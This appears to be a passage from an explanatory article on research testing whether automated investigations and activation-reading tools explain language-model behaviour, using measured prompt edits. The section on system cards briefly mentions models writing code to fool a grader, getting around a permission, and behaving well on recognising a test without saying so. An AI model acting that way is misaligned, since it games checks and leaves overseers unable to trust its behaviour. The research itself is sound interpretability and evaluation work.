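The judge is independent in that it didn't run the experiments. But in the main evaluation, the judge and the investigator were both Claude Opus 4.6, so the judge may miss the same errors as the investigator. Karvonen and colleagues averaged five of the judge's scores for each investigation and kept those with a mean of at least 8 out of 10.

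In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses was wrong.

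That pair alone fits several explanations. Gemma might make the mistake with any meaningful names, or only with the exact words "max" and "min", or the rest of the program might contribute. The investigator therefore tried further edits.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Parameters named `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Parameters named `range` and `offset` | 20% |
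| Parameters named `a` and `min` | 17% |
| Parameters named `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Parameters named `max` and `offset` | 7% |
| Parameters named `a` and `b` | 3% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the program | 93% |
| A comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| A request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The results fit the explanation that a pair of names misleads Gemma when it suggests the two ends of a range. The exact words don't seem to matter, since `upper` and `lower` often cause the mistake too. But meaningful names alone aren't enough, since `multiplier` and `offset` seldom cause it. The rest of the program makes no clear difference.

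### Why the measurements count and the explanations do not

Each CHIVE investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured rates. Karvonen and colleagues use only the rates as evidence. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers expect many to be partly wrong or to omit an important cause.

The report on `randomNum` shows why this caution is sensible. It considers whether Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to seem helpful. Asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate to 43%, and with 30 responses in each condition, chance is a poor explanation for such a large drop. The report marks the idea as refuted because many responses were still wrong, but reluctance to criticise the code may have contributed to the errors, or the request may have made Gemma check more carefully.

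The rates can also mislead, as rates from any edited prompt can. For their main test, the researchers removed edits that changed more than one factor and reran the others from a short description. About 90% passed each check. They also removed cases that had only a vague explanation, such as the choice of Sarah as the name of a story's heroine.

They then turned the edits into claims that a given change to the prompt would alter how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. They left out anything in between, including effects like the 44-point change from the request to find bugs, so the test consists of fairly clear cases.

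### Predicting edits with and without activations

The researchers used these claims to test whether access to a model's activations helps explain its behaviour. A second model, the predictor, read the original prompt and response and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features.

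The table shows each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
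| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same when the researchers studied a second model and when they put back the claims they had filtered out.

The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the website Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the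 predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

The experiment covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also didn't test the attribution difference that OpenAI's researchers used to choose features.

### What the authors say about system cards

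Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and Karvonen and colleagues discuss how far their result applies there. Most behaviours in their data are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer representation inside the model. The tools had also worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. In those tests, the hidden subject often appeared in the activations even though the prompt didn't mention it, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt.

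Their test also needs causes that an edit can isolate, and anyone who can edit the prompt could run the experiment directly. The tools matter most when no such edit exists, for example when researchers suspect that a model behaved well because it recognised a test but didn't say so. They think failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for the harder ones.

System cards often describe what a model believed, for instance that its way around a permission was legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it not believed that, which is a counterfactual claim. The paper advises treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence". It also notes that most case studies in system cards don't show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

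### Training models to predict the effect of edits

The measured outcomes were more useful as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. They then tested both models on two kinds of hint not used in training. In one, a user asked whether the writer of a forum post had behaved badly and added an opinion. The model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion.

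Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of cases where the verdict depended on the opinion and in 9% of cases where it didn't, so it was right about 86% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with hints, its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. The larger model improved less on the forum posts, because it still rarely answered yes. Both models also got better at predicting edits to transcripts from an automated safety test, which were unlike most of the training data.

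This doesn't seem to come from insight into their own workings. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did.

Training on the written explanations gave weaker results. The researchers showed the trained models' explanations to other models, which then predicted the effect of new edits. Weak predictors improved with the explanations, but strong ones became less accurate because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

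### Testing an explanation on new edits

An explanation should predict the outcome of edits that nobody used to form it, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. That last experiment applies this standard, and a developer can apply it without any of these tools. The score from CHIVE's judge is a weaker test because the investigator had already seen the experiments when it wrote the explanation.

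Suppose the shop's developer changes the date of the old email and the failures stop. This supports the date explanation. Before running any more tests, the developer writes down three predictions. If the shop reissues its policy with today's date, the failures will stop even with the original email in place. If a newer email promises 10 days, the assistant will answer 10 days. If a recent leaflet gives a two-year guarantee on soles and an older policy gives one year, the assistant will answer two years. The developer then runs each prompt enough times to rule out chance.

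The predictions should also be better than those someone could make without the explanation. To check this, a colleague who has seen only the original prompt and the wrong reply can write down predictions for the same edits. If the colleague's predictions are just as accurate, the explanation has added nothing measurable, just as the activation tools added nothing to the transcript.

Suppose the first two predictions hold but the assistant gives the older, one-year guarantee. The developer may decide that the assistant prefers recent documents only for refund periods. This narrower explanation fits all the results so far, but the developer used the guarantee result to form it, so that result can't also test it. Testing it requires new edits, perhaps one about exchanges and another about delivery times. As with contrast sets, success on every edit tried so far doesn't ensure success on the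 next.
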